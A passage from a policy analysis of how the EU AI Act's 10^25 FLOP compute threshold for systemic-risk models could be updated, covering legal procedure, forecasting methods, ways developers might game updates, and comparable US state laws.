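| Scrutiny by Parliament and Council | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
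| Publication and entry into force | ½ month | ½ month | ½ month |
| Total | 4½ months | 6½ months | 9½ months |

A contested change is unlikely to clear early, because both institutions would have to give up their chance to object. A tenfold increase would more realistically take at least six and a half months.

A typical large training run lasts two to six months. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. A developer could complete three such runs one after another in the time the Commission would take to change the threshold once. If the Commission proposed a lower threshold, developers would see the draft months before it took effect and could plan around it.

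Unless the Commission added a transition period, a lower threshold would still cover finished models, because the presumption depends on a model's training compute, not its training date. But it would come too late to deter the developer in the earlier example, who was weighing whether to stay below the threshold. The regulator in that example had three tenths of a model's commercial life to act. An update that takes six and a half months would use up more than half the commercial life of a model sold for one year, even if the Commission started work on the day of release. Updating can still prevent the same method from working for the next few years.

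Changing the threshold by delegated act is not much quicker than legislation when the legislature is in a hurry. The Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, for Parliament's research service). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal. The institutions were trying to finish before 2 August, when duties they wanted to postpone would have begun. By contrast, the AI Act itself took more than three years.

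### The treaty limits

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. The EU's Court of Justice treats an element as essential if it calls for political choices that belong to the legislature, such as how to balance conflicting interests. In 2012 the court annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders, partly because they gave border guards powers over people and ships that could interfere with fundamental rights.

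Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, is arguably a choice of that kind. The threshold determines which companies have the stricter duties, and the increase would release many of them at once. Deciding how much risk to accept in return for lower costs looks political, especially when governments request the increase to help companies in their own countries.

The Commission seems to have the stronger case for being allowed to raise the threshold to 10^26. Parliament and the Council gave it the power to update this number and kept the right to object. The number supports only a presumption, so the legal definition of the category would stay the same, and a model below 10^26 with high-impact capabilities would still belong in it. The courts have also tolerated contentious delegated acts. In September 2025, the General Court dismissed Austria's challenge to the one on gas and nuclear investments.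 The Commission's power must still have a limit. A threshold of 10^30, far beyond any known training run, would leave the presumption with nothing to apply to, which would in effect repeal part of the law.

The power's stated purpose constrains the Commission more tightly than Article 290 does. The Commission may act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It can justify raising the threshold to 10^26 with evidence that the frontier has moved. If its records showed that it wanted to ease the burden on European companies, a court could find that it had used the power for a purpose the legislature did not authorize.

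Lowering the threshold is more likely to lead to litigation than raising it. Parliament, the Council and any member state can challenge a delegated act without showing that it harms them. A company newly brought under the stricter duties by a lower threshold would have a motive to sue and a good chance that a court would hear its case. If the threshold rises, the companies it releases have no reason to sue, and members of the public who fear the models would struggle to show that the change concerns them directly.

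The *Meroni* line of cases limits who may set the threshold. In 1958 the Court ruled that the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, could not give broad discretion to outside bodies that ran a scrap metal scheme. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and it had to supervise their use. The Court has since been more lenient. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to restrict short selling (bets that a price will fall), because the law set precise conditions and judges could review the regulator's decisions.

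The AI Office is part of the Commission, so *Meroni* does not stop it from preparing an update. The scientific panel can recommend a number, but the Commission could not bind itself to adopt whatever the panel recommends. A formula that tied the threshold to the largest known training run would be harder to judge under *Meroni*. Developers often keep their compute secret and outside estimates differ, so a research institute that supplied the figure would in effect choose the threshold. The Commission could solve this by checking and adopting every figure itself, but that would bring back much of the delay a formula is meant to avoid.

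The Commission has much more freedom to change the 10^23 FLOP figure it uses as an indication that a model counts as general-purpose at all, because that figure appears only in its guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the working paper from earlier in the year, which had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure tenfold within a few months, without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Unlike a number in Article 51, however, the guidelines do not bind the courts.

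### The dispute over 10^26

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the legislature had intended. The date was hardly feasible, because the Commission would have had to adopt the act by about 2 May to allow for the ordinary objection period. That was also the target date for a code of practice that the submission already described as late.

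The submission makes a better argument about incentives. If a model sits just below the threshold and every later modification counts toward the total, a company might skip a small safety improvement to avoid crossing the line. This is a real drawback of a cumulative count, but raising the threshold to 10^26 would only move the problem to models just below the new line. In the longer term, the submission favors testing capabilities directly, although it concedes that benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack a standard method.

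By July 2025, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article from the news service MLex. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision on the grounds that the number was out of date, and wanted a rebuttal mechanism to go with it. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. It preferred to use a delegated act and keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

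The Act already lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk, so the experts presumably wanted a more workable version of this process. The Commission had described the process in its guidelines less than two weeks earlier. According to Orrick's summary, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one at 8 × 10^25. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having posed systemic risk from the moment it met the legal condition, so a provider gains nothing by using the process to delay.

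A rebuttal mechanism and a higher threshold both reduce the number of harmless models under the stricter duties. Rebuttal removes models from the category one at a time, based on evidence, while a higher threshold removes every model in the affected range without review. The experts' combination makes sense if the Commission raises the threshold moderately and uses rebuttal for the models still above it.

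Other critics doubt that any compute threshold will work for long. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that compute could soon become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and small specialized models improve. It recommends that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the views are the authors' own. The AI Office could act on part of this recommendation by adding benchmarks, but removing the compute presumption would almost certainly require the legislature to act.

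The main argument against raising the threshold is that training has become more efficient. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023, so an increase based on the size of the leading runs would exempt models more capable than those that originally worried lawmakers. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a threshold ten times lower for models built from existing ones. Safety groups have also taken a harder line since the incidents of 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organizations called for full enforcement and for the EU to verify what providers claim about their compute. By Uuk's account, the letter takes no position on what the threshold should be. But verification matters at any threshold, because raising it would not make compute harder to misreport.

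The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Supporters of 10^26 want the category to contain the leading models of the day, a position taken in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Opponents care about whether a model is dangerous, and a model does not become safer because others have overtaken it. The wording of Article 51(3) favors the supporters, since it refers to the state of the art and not to a fixed level of danger.

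### What has changed so far

By December 2026 the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on the threshold, and there was no public sign of a draft. In February, Bertuzzi reported on an internal Commission list of measures for the year (*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). The law firm Simmons & Simmons summarized the list in *AI View* (2026) as including a delegated act, tentatively scheduled for 2026, that might revise the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

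The AI Board, which represents member states, met on 18 November. Uuk's summary of the meeting covers topics from autonomous vehicles to AI literacy but does not mention revising the threshold. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in December, the act could not take effect before March 2027 unless Parliament and the Council both cleared it early.

The Omnibus did not change the threshold. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25 in Article 51 and marks no amendments there or in Article 52. Article 97 changed only to add two unrelated powers to the list. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, while many duties for high-risk systems moved to 2027 and 2028. The Commission succeeded in keeping the threshold out of the simplification package,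 as it had wanted, but then did not use the separate route it had preferred.

### More models for individual designation

Any increase in the threshold widens the range in which the Commission has to prove its case. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Today Meta would have to show that such a model poses no systemic risk. With a threshold of 10^26, the Commission would have to show that it matches the frontier or has an equivalent impact. That would be reasonable for Llama, because newer models are far more capable. The difficult cases are new models in the same range that use better methods.

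Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 models exceed 10^25 FLOP and 10 of them exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 removes the presumption from 50 models. If 5 of those still match the most capable models, through distillation or heavy computation when they run, the Commission has to find them among the 50 and write a decision for each. Under the old threshold, it would have to consider up to 45 requests from providers of the weaker models, but those providers would do the testing and assemble the evidence.

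A higher threshold therefore saves the Commission work only if it doesn't closely examine the models it has released from the extra duties. If it does, the evaluation unit, which Stan counted at 36 people, takes on work that providers now do. An error under the lower threshold usually means that a company does safety work on a harmless model, while an error under the higher one means that a capable model has no extra duties.

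The order of the Commission's priorities would make this harder. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Commission scheduled a possible revision of the threshold but, in the same list, put off further work on the qualitative criteria for designation. If it follows that order, it will have to assess more models individually before it has settled how to do so.

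## Methods for calculating an updated threshold

Experts disagree on whether a delegated act should set the new threshold above or below 10^25 FLOP, and the answer depends on the threshold's purpose. A frontier-tracking threshold is meant to keep covering only the leading models, while a fixed-capability threshold is meant to keep covering models of a given ability. On present trends, the first rises every year as the largest training runs grow, and the second falls as training becomes more efficient.

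### Reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it

The main reason to lower the threshold, as in the dispute over 10^26, is that better algorithms achieve the same performance with less computation. Heim and Koessler accept this argument but also give reasons to raise the threshold. Experience may show that models above it pose little risk. As computing gets cheaper, smaller developers also cross the threshold. The duties are a greater burden for them, and each additional developer takes up the regulator's time.

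Four outside experts made similar points in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They add that society adapts. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix them. But a model can also become more dangerous over time, because the number and skill of malicious users, which Heim and Koessler count among the relevant factors, can both grow.

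A regulator's limited capacity is a weaker reason to change the threshold than the others, because it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is and a larger budget could fix it. It also fits poorly with the law, which lets the Commission change the threshold to reflect the state of the art. A staff shortage at the AI Office is not evidence of a change in the state of the art.

### Two years from the same starting point

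Suppose the largest training runs grow by a factor g each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor e each year. After t years, the two kinds of threshold stand at

frontier-tracking: 10^25 × g^t

fixed-capability: 10^25 / e^t

With g = 5 and e = 3, the frontier-tracking threshold after two years is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the fixed-capability threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The first is (5 × 3)^2, or 225, times the second. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of those two years is far below the frontier-tracking threshold, but matching its capabilities at the start would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, eighteen times the original threshold.

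Estimates of g are fairly close. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows by a factor of about 4 a year, and Erben and colleagues estimate a factor of 4 to 5. The research institute Epoch AI uses 4.6 in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Over two years, these rates give a frontier-tracking threshold between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26.

Estimates of e vary much more. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate had risen to about 4. The table starts from 10^25 and compares each result with a frontier-tracking threshold of 2.5 × 10^26.

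| Assumed efficiency gain | Fixed-capability threshold after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 3.0 × 10^24 | 82-fold |
| Halves every 8 months | 1.3 × 10^24 | 200-fold |
| Falls 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225-fold |
| Falls 4 times a year | 6.3 × 10^23 | 400-fold |
| Halves every 5 months | 3.6 × 10^23 | about 700-fold |

A regulator can therefore calculate a frontier-tracking threshold to within a factor of two. Estimates for a fixed-capability threshold vary eightfold, and the lowest falls well within the range of ordinary models.

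Comparing individual models gives a rough check on these rates. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, a better model released 21 months later. That is 6.4 times less compute, or a factor of at least 2.9 a year. Comparing V3 with GPT-4o, which it roughly matched and which came out only seven months earlier, gives a factor of more than 60 a year. But Epoch inferred GPT-4o's compute from its test scores, a method that errs by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size greatly changes an annual rate calculated over seven months. Proper experiments would be better evidence, but Erben and colleagues say they are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading models and suggest that regulators might fund some themselves.

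The method fails for reasoning models. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed in October 2024 that letting a model think before it answers was like a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the Commission divided the threshold by 100,000, it would fall to 10^20 FLOP, which a single Nvidia A100 chip can perform in less than four days at its rated speed.

A lowered threshold also covers old models that are much weaker than new ones trained with the same compute. Erben and colleagues mention limiting a lower threshold to models developed after a certain date, though they think this would complicate the rules considerably. They would rather use other legal tools when a capability spreads to models trained with less compute, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

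### The recommendation of 10^26

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to track the frontier, covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models and leaving the AI Office to individually designate any others that concern it. They recommend 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 covers earlier generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre published the study without adopting its conclusions.

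The forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP covers three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, its confidence intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is wide enough to support almost any policy. The present threshold is close to the stated aim if 25 models exceed it, but if 2,007 do, the AI Office could not even read the notifications.

The latest detailed public count is near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it cannot rule out, but its list ends around mid-2025 and omits all of today's leading models. Outsiders cannot determine the current number without the Commission's official list.

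Epoch's 33 models come from twelve developers. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for these models had expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. By that measure, the old threshold was still working in mid-2025, although it caught more models than Erben and colleagues wanted. Much of the paperwork is also common to all of a company's models, so the number of companies may be the better guide to the regulator's workload.

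The exact position of the threshold greatly affects which models it covers. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, nine are within a factor of two of 10^25, which is about the size of the error in Epoch's less precise estimates. Only two are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch labels speculative. Even if all eight models without a figure were above 10^26, the recommended threshold would have covered only ten models when the study came out.

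A threshold of 10^26 would cover as few as 10 or 20 models for only about a year. Epoch's median projection is about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its slower and faster scenarios give about 10 and 80 for 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the present threshold. These are all running totals, so they include models that their developers have since replaced or withdrawn.

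The Commission may already have missed that year. If the recommended threshold of 10^26 was right in mid-2025 and training runs have kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the equivalent threshold in March 2027, the earliest a new act could be expected to apply, is about 1.3 × 10^27. Any fixed number will go out of date in the same way, so the study also considers how to keep updating it.

### A formula, a schedule or a standing body

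One method sets the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one tenth. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, such a threshold captures a fairly steady number of models each year. Around 7 models fall within a factor of about 3 of the largest at the time, around 15 within a factor of 10, and around 21 or 22 within a factor of about 32, all with wide uncertainty. One tenth is therefore close to what Erben and colleagues want. Epoch's figures are lower, and it counts only notable models whose compute it can estimate. Its median scenario has 11 models within a factor of 10 of the largest in 2030.

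The fraction can also take account of efficiency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. If the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, last year's largest used 1/4.6 of the compute of today's. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, a developer can now match last year's model with a third of that compute, so the threshold would have to be about 1/14 of today's largest run to cover everything less than a year behind. Faster progress in algorithms would call for a smaller fraction, but the threshold would still rise with the frontier. A regulator who cares only about the leaders can therefore account for both trends with one fraction, as long as both stay steady. A regulator who cares about a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, still needs a threshold that falls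 as efficiency improves.

Another method is to review the threshold at set intervals, after consulting companies and technical experts. Because training compute roughly doubles every six months, Erben and colleagues propose that each review set the threshold for the training runs expected at the time of the next review. They also suggest publishing a non-binding forecast of the future threshold, so that developers can tell before starting a training run whether the model is likely to exceed it. If compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, a forecast starting at 10^26 would show 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^26 after six months and 4 to 5 × 10^26 after a year.

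In the last method, a permanent body, such as the AI Office or a scientific panel, follows developments continuously and changes the threshold when the evidence justifies it. Such a body builds expertise that a committee that meets only occasionally cannot, but it needs more staff and gives developers less warning.

The study's executive summary and Chapter 4 recommend different approaches. The executive summary proposes reviews twice a year, run by the enforcement authority with expert advice, and uses continuous monitoring to trigger an extra review when something unexpected happens. In Chapter 4, the authors "gravitate towards ongoing assessment through a dedicated regulatory body" and accept more uncertainty for companies in exchange for a faster response. The AI Office could combine the two by monitoring continuously and normally proposing changes on two fixed dates a year. It would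 still have to decide whether developers can rely on the threshold staying the same between those dates.

European procedure reduces the speed advantage of a standing body over six-monthly reviews. A delegated act would usually take more than six months, so a second review would begin before the change from the first had taken effect. A standing body that spotted a breakthrough in a week would also have to wait for a delegated act. Only a formula could change the threshold without a new act each time, but it also raises the greatest legal doubts about handing the choice to outsiders.

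### How developers can game the update

The formula is the easiest of the three to manipulate, because it can depend on a single figure that one company controls. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest known training run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is above it. If the leading developer then discloses a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the unchanged model falls below it.

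The leading developer chooses when to disclose, and it may not want to help the rival that benefits in this example. But disclosure also drops the leader's own smaller models below the threshold, and it adds no duties for the leader's largest model, which would have been above the threshold anyway. If the leader has no models in the affected range, it does better by keeping quiet, which leaves competitors under the stricter rules.

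Training a larger model to raise the threshold is expensive. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 2 × 10^27 operations cost about $1.4 billion. Overstating a run's compute costs almost nothing, and the rules allow for some imprecision in honest reports. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so a developer that used 5 × 10^26 operations could report up to 7.1 × 10^26, which would raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 7.1 × 10^25.

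Erben and colleagues suggest basing the formula on the overall trend among leading models instead of the single largest run. A median works in a similar way. If the five largest known runs are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 × 10^26, their median is 3 × 10^26, and a threshold set at a tenth of the median is 3 × 10^25. If the largest run grew to 2 × 10^27, neither would change. To shift them, a company would have to disclose several large runs or coordinate with others. However, the threshold also responds later when one developer actually pulls ahead.

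Developers can time their launches around scheduled reviews. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 and a developer has a model at 1.5 × 10^26 that is ready for sale in May. If everyone expects the July review to raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26, the developer can postpone the launch for two months and avoid the extra duties. The forecast that Erben and colleagues recommend would make this easier, since opportunists could use it as well as honest planners. In Europe the wait would be longer, because the new threshold has to get through Parliament and the Council. For a model with a commercial life of about a year, the lost sales might cost more than compliance.

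A developer can also time what it reveals. Erben and colleagues would have each review consider how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved and how far efficiency has advanced. Developers supply most of this evidence. A company that has found a much more efficient way to train models has a reason to publish it just after a review instead of just before it, so that it doesn't count toward lowering the threshold until the next review. The company also has commercial reasons to keep the method secret, and an outsider could not tell which motive mattered more.

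Replacing a fixed date with a standing body still leaves companies an incentive to disclose selectively. Erben and colleagues warn that a company could reveal a capability it never intends to sell, just to trigger an assessment. For instance, a laboratory might publish striking results from an experimental model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the regulator responds by lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24, competitors with commercial models just above that figure take on new duties, while the laboratory takes on none because it has nothing on the market. A minimum period between changes would make this tactic less effective, but it would also slow the response to a real breakthrough, so Erben and colleagues pair it with an emergency procedure.

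All of these defenses work better if the regulator can check compute figures for itself. Erben and colleagues would ask each developer for two estimates, one based on the model's parameters and training data and the other on the chips used and how long they ran. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 9 × 10^24, and the discrepancy would be no larger than one between honest estimates. Records from cloud companies would help, but around 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and some developers use their own.

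Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. They propose this only as a way to catch underreporting, which is a breach, but it may be more useful for finding efficient models below the threshold. If a developer's figure is correct, the Commission has found a model it might want to designate, along with new evidence on how fast efficiency is improving.

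### Regulating developers instead of models

Some critics think that no method of updating will work, because training compute is the wrong thing to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that even an expert body that constantly revised the threshold would be adjusting a proxy that keeps getting worse. Their main evidence is OpenAI's small reasoning models. o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming only a few months after o1 appeared. Epoch AI believes that o3-mini and OpenAI's other small reasoning models took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so they probably fell below both the threshold for the European presumption and the higher American thresholds that Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind.

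They also expect the definition of training compute to get harder to apply. A regulator has to decide whether failed training runs count, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then trains a new model on that design with far less compute. The regulator has to decide whether the new model has the same status as the old one. Developers can plan their training around each of these decisions, and changes in training methods raise new questions.

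In their view, switching to tests of dangerous capabilities would not solve the problem, because developers would have a reason not to look for bad results if those results triggered the duties. This is a serious difficulty for any update that adds benchmark scores to the European threshold, unless the regulator runs the tests itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate large developers directly. In their sample text, the rules apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration. The duties would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models internally, and nobody would have to decide where one model ends and another begins.

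The European rules already address part of the objection because their compute total includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude those stages from "training compute". They cite estimates that later training takes 10 to 20% of the total at leading companies. If it made up a fifth of the total, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and exceed the 10^25 threshold. But the European total does not include compute spent answering requests. Counting later training also does not help when reinforcement learning adds a lot of ability for very little compute, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to.

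Erben and colleagues agree that compute thresholds would become useless if progress came mainly from improvements to existing models that need little compute. They concede in their summary that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened, though chapter 4 reports no sign that it has broken. Ansari, writing more than a year later, still considers training compute a useful first screen but not a way to govern a model after training. A mediocre proxy is good enough if the regulator uses the threshold only to decide which models to examine first, as long as someone also checks models below it.

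A spending threshold also needs updating, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updates much less often because companies change more slowly than models. Epoch's data support only a modest difference. The cost of the hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, while compute has grown 4.6-fold. At those rates, a fixed compute threshold falls behind the frontier by a factor of ten in about 18 months, and a fixed spending threshold does so in about 25. Total research spending may grow more slowly than the cost of the largest cluster, which would support their expectation.

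Companies could try to stay under the threshold by splitting their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Banking regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as one. There are also so few firms at the frontier that an artificial split would be obvious. This reply seems right about corporate structure but is less convincing about accounting, because a company near $1 billion has some freedom to label research spending as product development, and an outsider would struggle to check what it "plans to spend".

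Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous models may come from companies well behind the leaders. If many firms could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a spending threshold would miss most of them. Their partial answer is to make society more resilient and still supervise the leaders, whose models would pose risks of their own. A more immediate gap is that a newcomer that matched the frontier on a budget of $300 million would be exempt, just as an efficient model is exempt from a compute threshold.

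A combined trigger would narrow both gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss regulating a whole company once it has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP or spent $100 million on the compute for one. They also mention requiring both a large model and high annual spending, which would exempt more companies but let a developer avoid regulation by staying below either limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises lawmakers to provide a way to replace the measure, as well as the number, when the measure stops serving its purpose.

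The AI Act attaches the systemic-risk duties to models, so moving them to companies would take new legislation, not just a delegated act by the Commission. The Commission could still use research spending informally to decide which developers to ask for information early. A developer that spends billions on research and reports no model above the threshold is an obvious candidate.

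## What power American and South Korean laws give agencies over the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model and change the threshold. No AI law now in force in the United States gives an agency either power. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and in each state an agency can only recommend a different threshold to the legislature. South Korea's government can set its threshold by decree. Two American measures would have given agencies more control, but President Trump revoked one and California's governor vetoed the other.

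### Advice to the legislature

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on "whether and how to update" these definitions, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

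An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee lists this among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped independent audits and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million.

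A recommendation takes a long time to become law. An ordinary California bill that passes in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, a threshold meant to track the frontier will be almost five times too low by the time it applies, even if it was right when the department recommended it.

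New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that must report every year from 2028, including any updates it recommends to the law. The office can also make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", and may consider additional reporting requirements.

The office almost certainly could not use its rulemaking power to change the 10^26 threshold, because the number is in the statute and a regulation cannot override a statute. It also could not easily demand compute figures from developers below the threshold, since the Act applies only to frontier models.

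The office does have some control over how developers count operations. The New York total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Act doesn't specify whether to include the operations that another model uses to generate training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate the data. The model is above the threshold only if the office counts both. A rule on this point would close or open a loophole without changing the threshold.

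New York has also shown that a legislature can move quickly. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendments that produced the current text on 6 January 2026, and Governor Hochul signed them on 27 March, 80 days later. A European delegated act would usually take more than twice as long. However, the governor had negotiated the amendments with lawmakers, so they faced less resistance than a contested change would.

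The amendments made it easier to game the law through distillation. The original Act covered distilled models, according to Maldonado's article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The amendments removed that coverage, along with a $100 million floor on training cost. A developer can now keep a large teacher model to itself and sell a student model that took less than 10^26 operations to train. The teacher may still be subject to the law, because New York requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

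Illinois is the third state that Maldonado counts. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold and cumulative count as New York's law. The enrolled bill, *SB0315*, requires the state's emergency management agency to produce its first report by 1 January 2029, with "recommended updates to this Act, if any".

The New York and Illinois laws let the state "designate" federal rules that a developer may follow in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules, but neither state can designate a model. DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or about 3.5% of the state threshold. If a developer released a model today that matched the most capable models with that much compute, a state agency could describe it in the next annual report but would have to wait for the legislature to act.

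### Power to adjust a number

SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, used two very different methods of updating its threshold as it went through revisions, which the Institute for Law & AI compares in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, or if it was trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared to a 10^26 model in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis, *SB 1047*, describes a similar alternative.

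This wording fixed the threshold at a level of capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. The compute threshold would therefore have fallen without action by a regulator or a new law.

However, nobody was responsible for publishing the current figure. Each developer would have estimated it, and a court might have disagreed years later. The test also started from training compute, so it's unclear whether it would have covered a model that performed well mainly because it used a lot of compute on each request.

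After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the capability test with a cost floor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows that an agency could then have changed both compute thresholds but not the cost floors, although accounts of the final bill differ on whether the thresholds could be updated.

Until 2027, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, it replaced the compute figure with "a quantity of computing power determined by the Government Operations Agency", a state body. The agency had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, to update two thresholds, one for initial training and one for fine-tuning an existing covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed its first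 deadline, the original figures stayed in force until it acted.

The $100 million floor remained in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. Inside Global Tech reads the bill the same way. Because a model had to exceed both limits, the floor took away most of the agency's power to lower the threshold. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 to catch more efficient models, those models would still have been exempt on cost. In fact, at those prices $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so any compute threshold below that figure would have had no effect. (*Legal Considerations* assumes a higher price, at which a 10^26 model already cost more than $100 million.)

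As computing prices fell, the cost floor would have exempted larger models each year. If prices halved, a developer could use 2.9 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The agency could have raised its own threshold to keep up with the frontier, but it couldn't have stopped the exemption from growing. Developers also assessed the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training, which gave a company near the limit some room to choose a favorable estimate.

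The agency had more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold. That threshold was initially 3 × 10^25 operations, with a cost floor of $10 million. At the same prices, $10 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so the agency could have cut the threshold roughly in half before the cost floor made further cuts ineffective.

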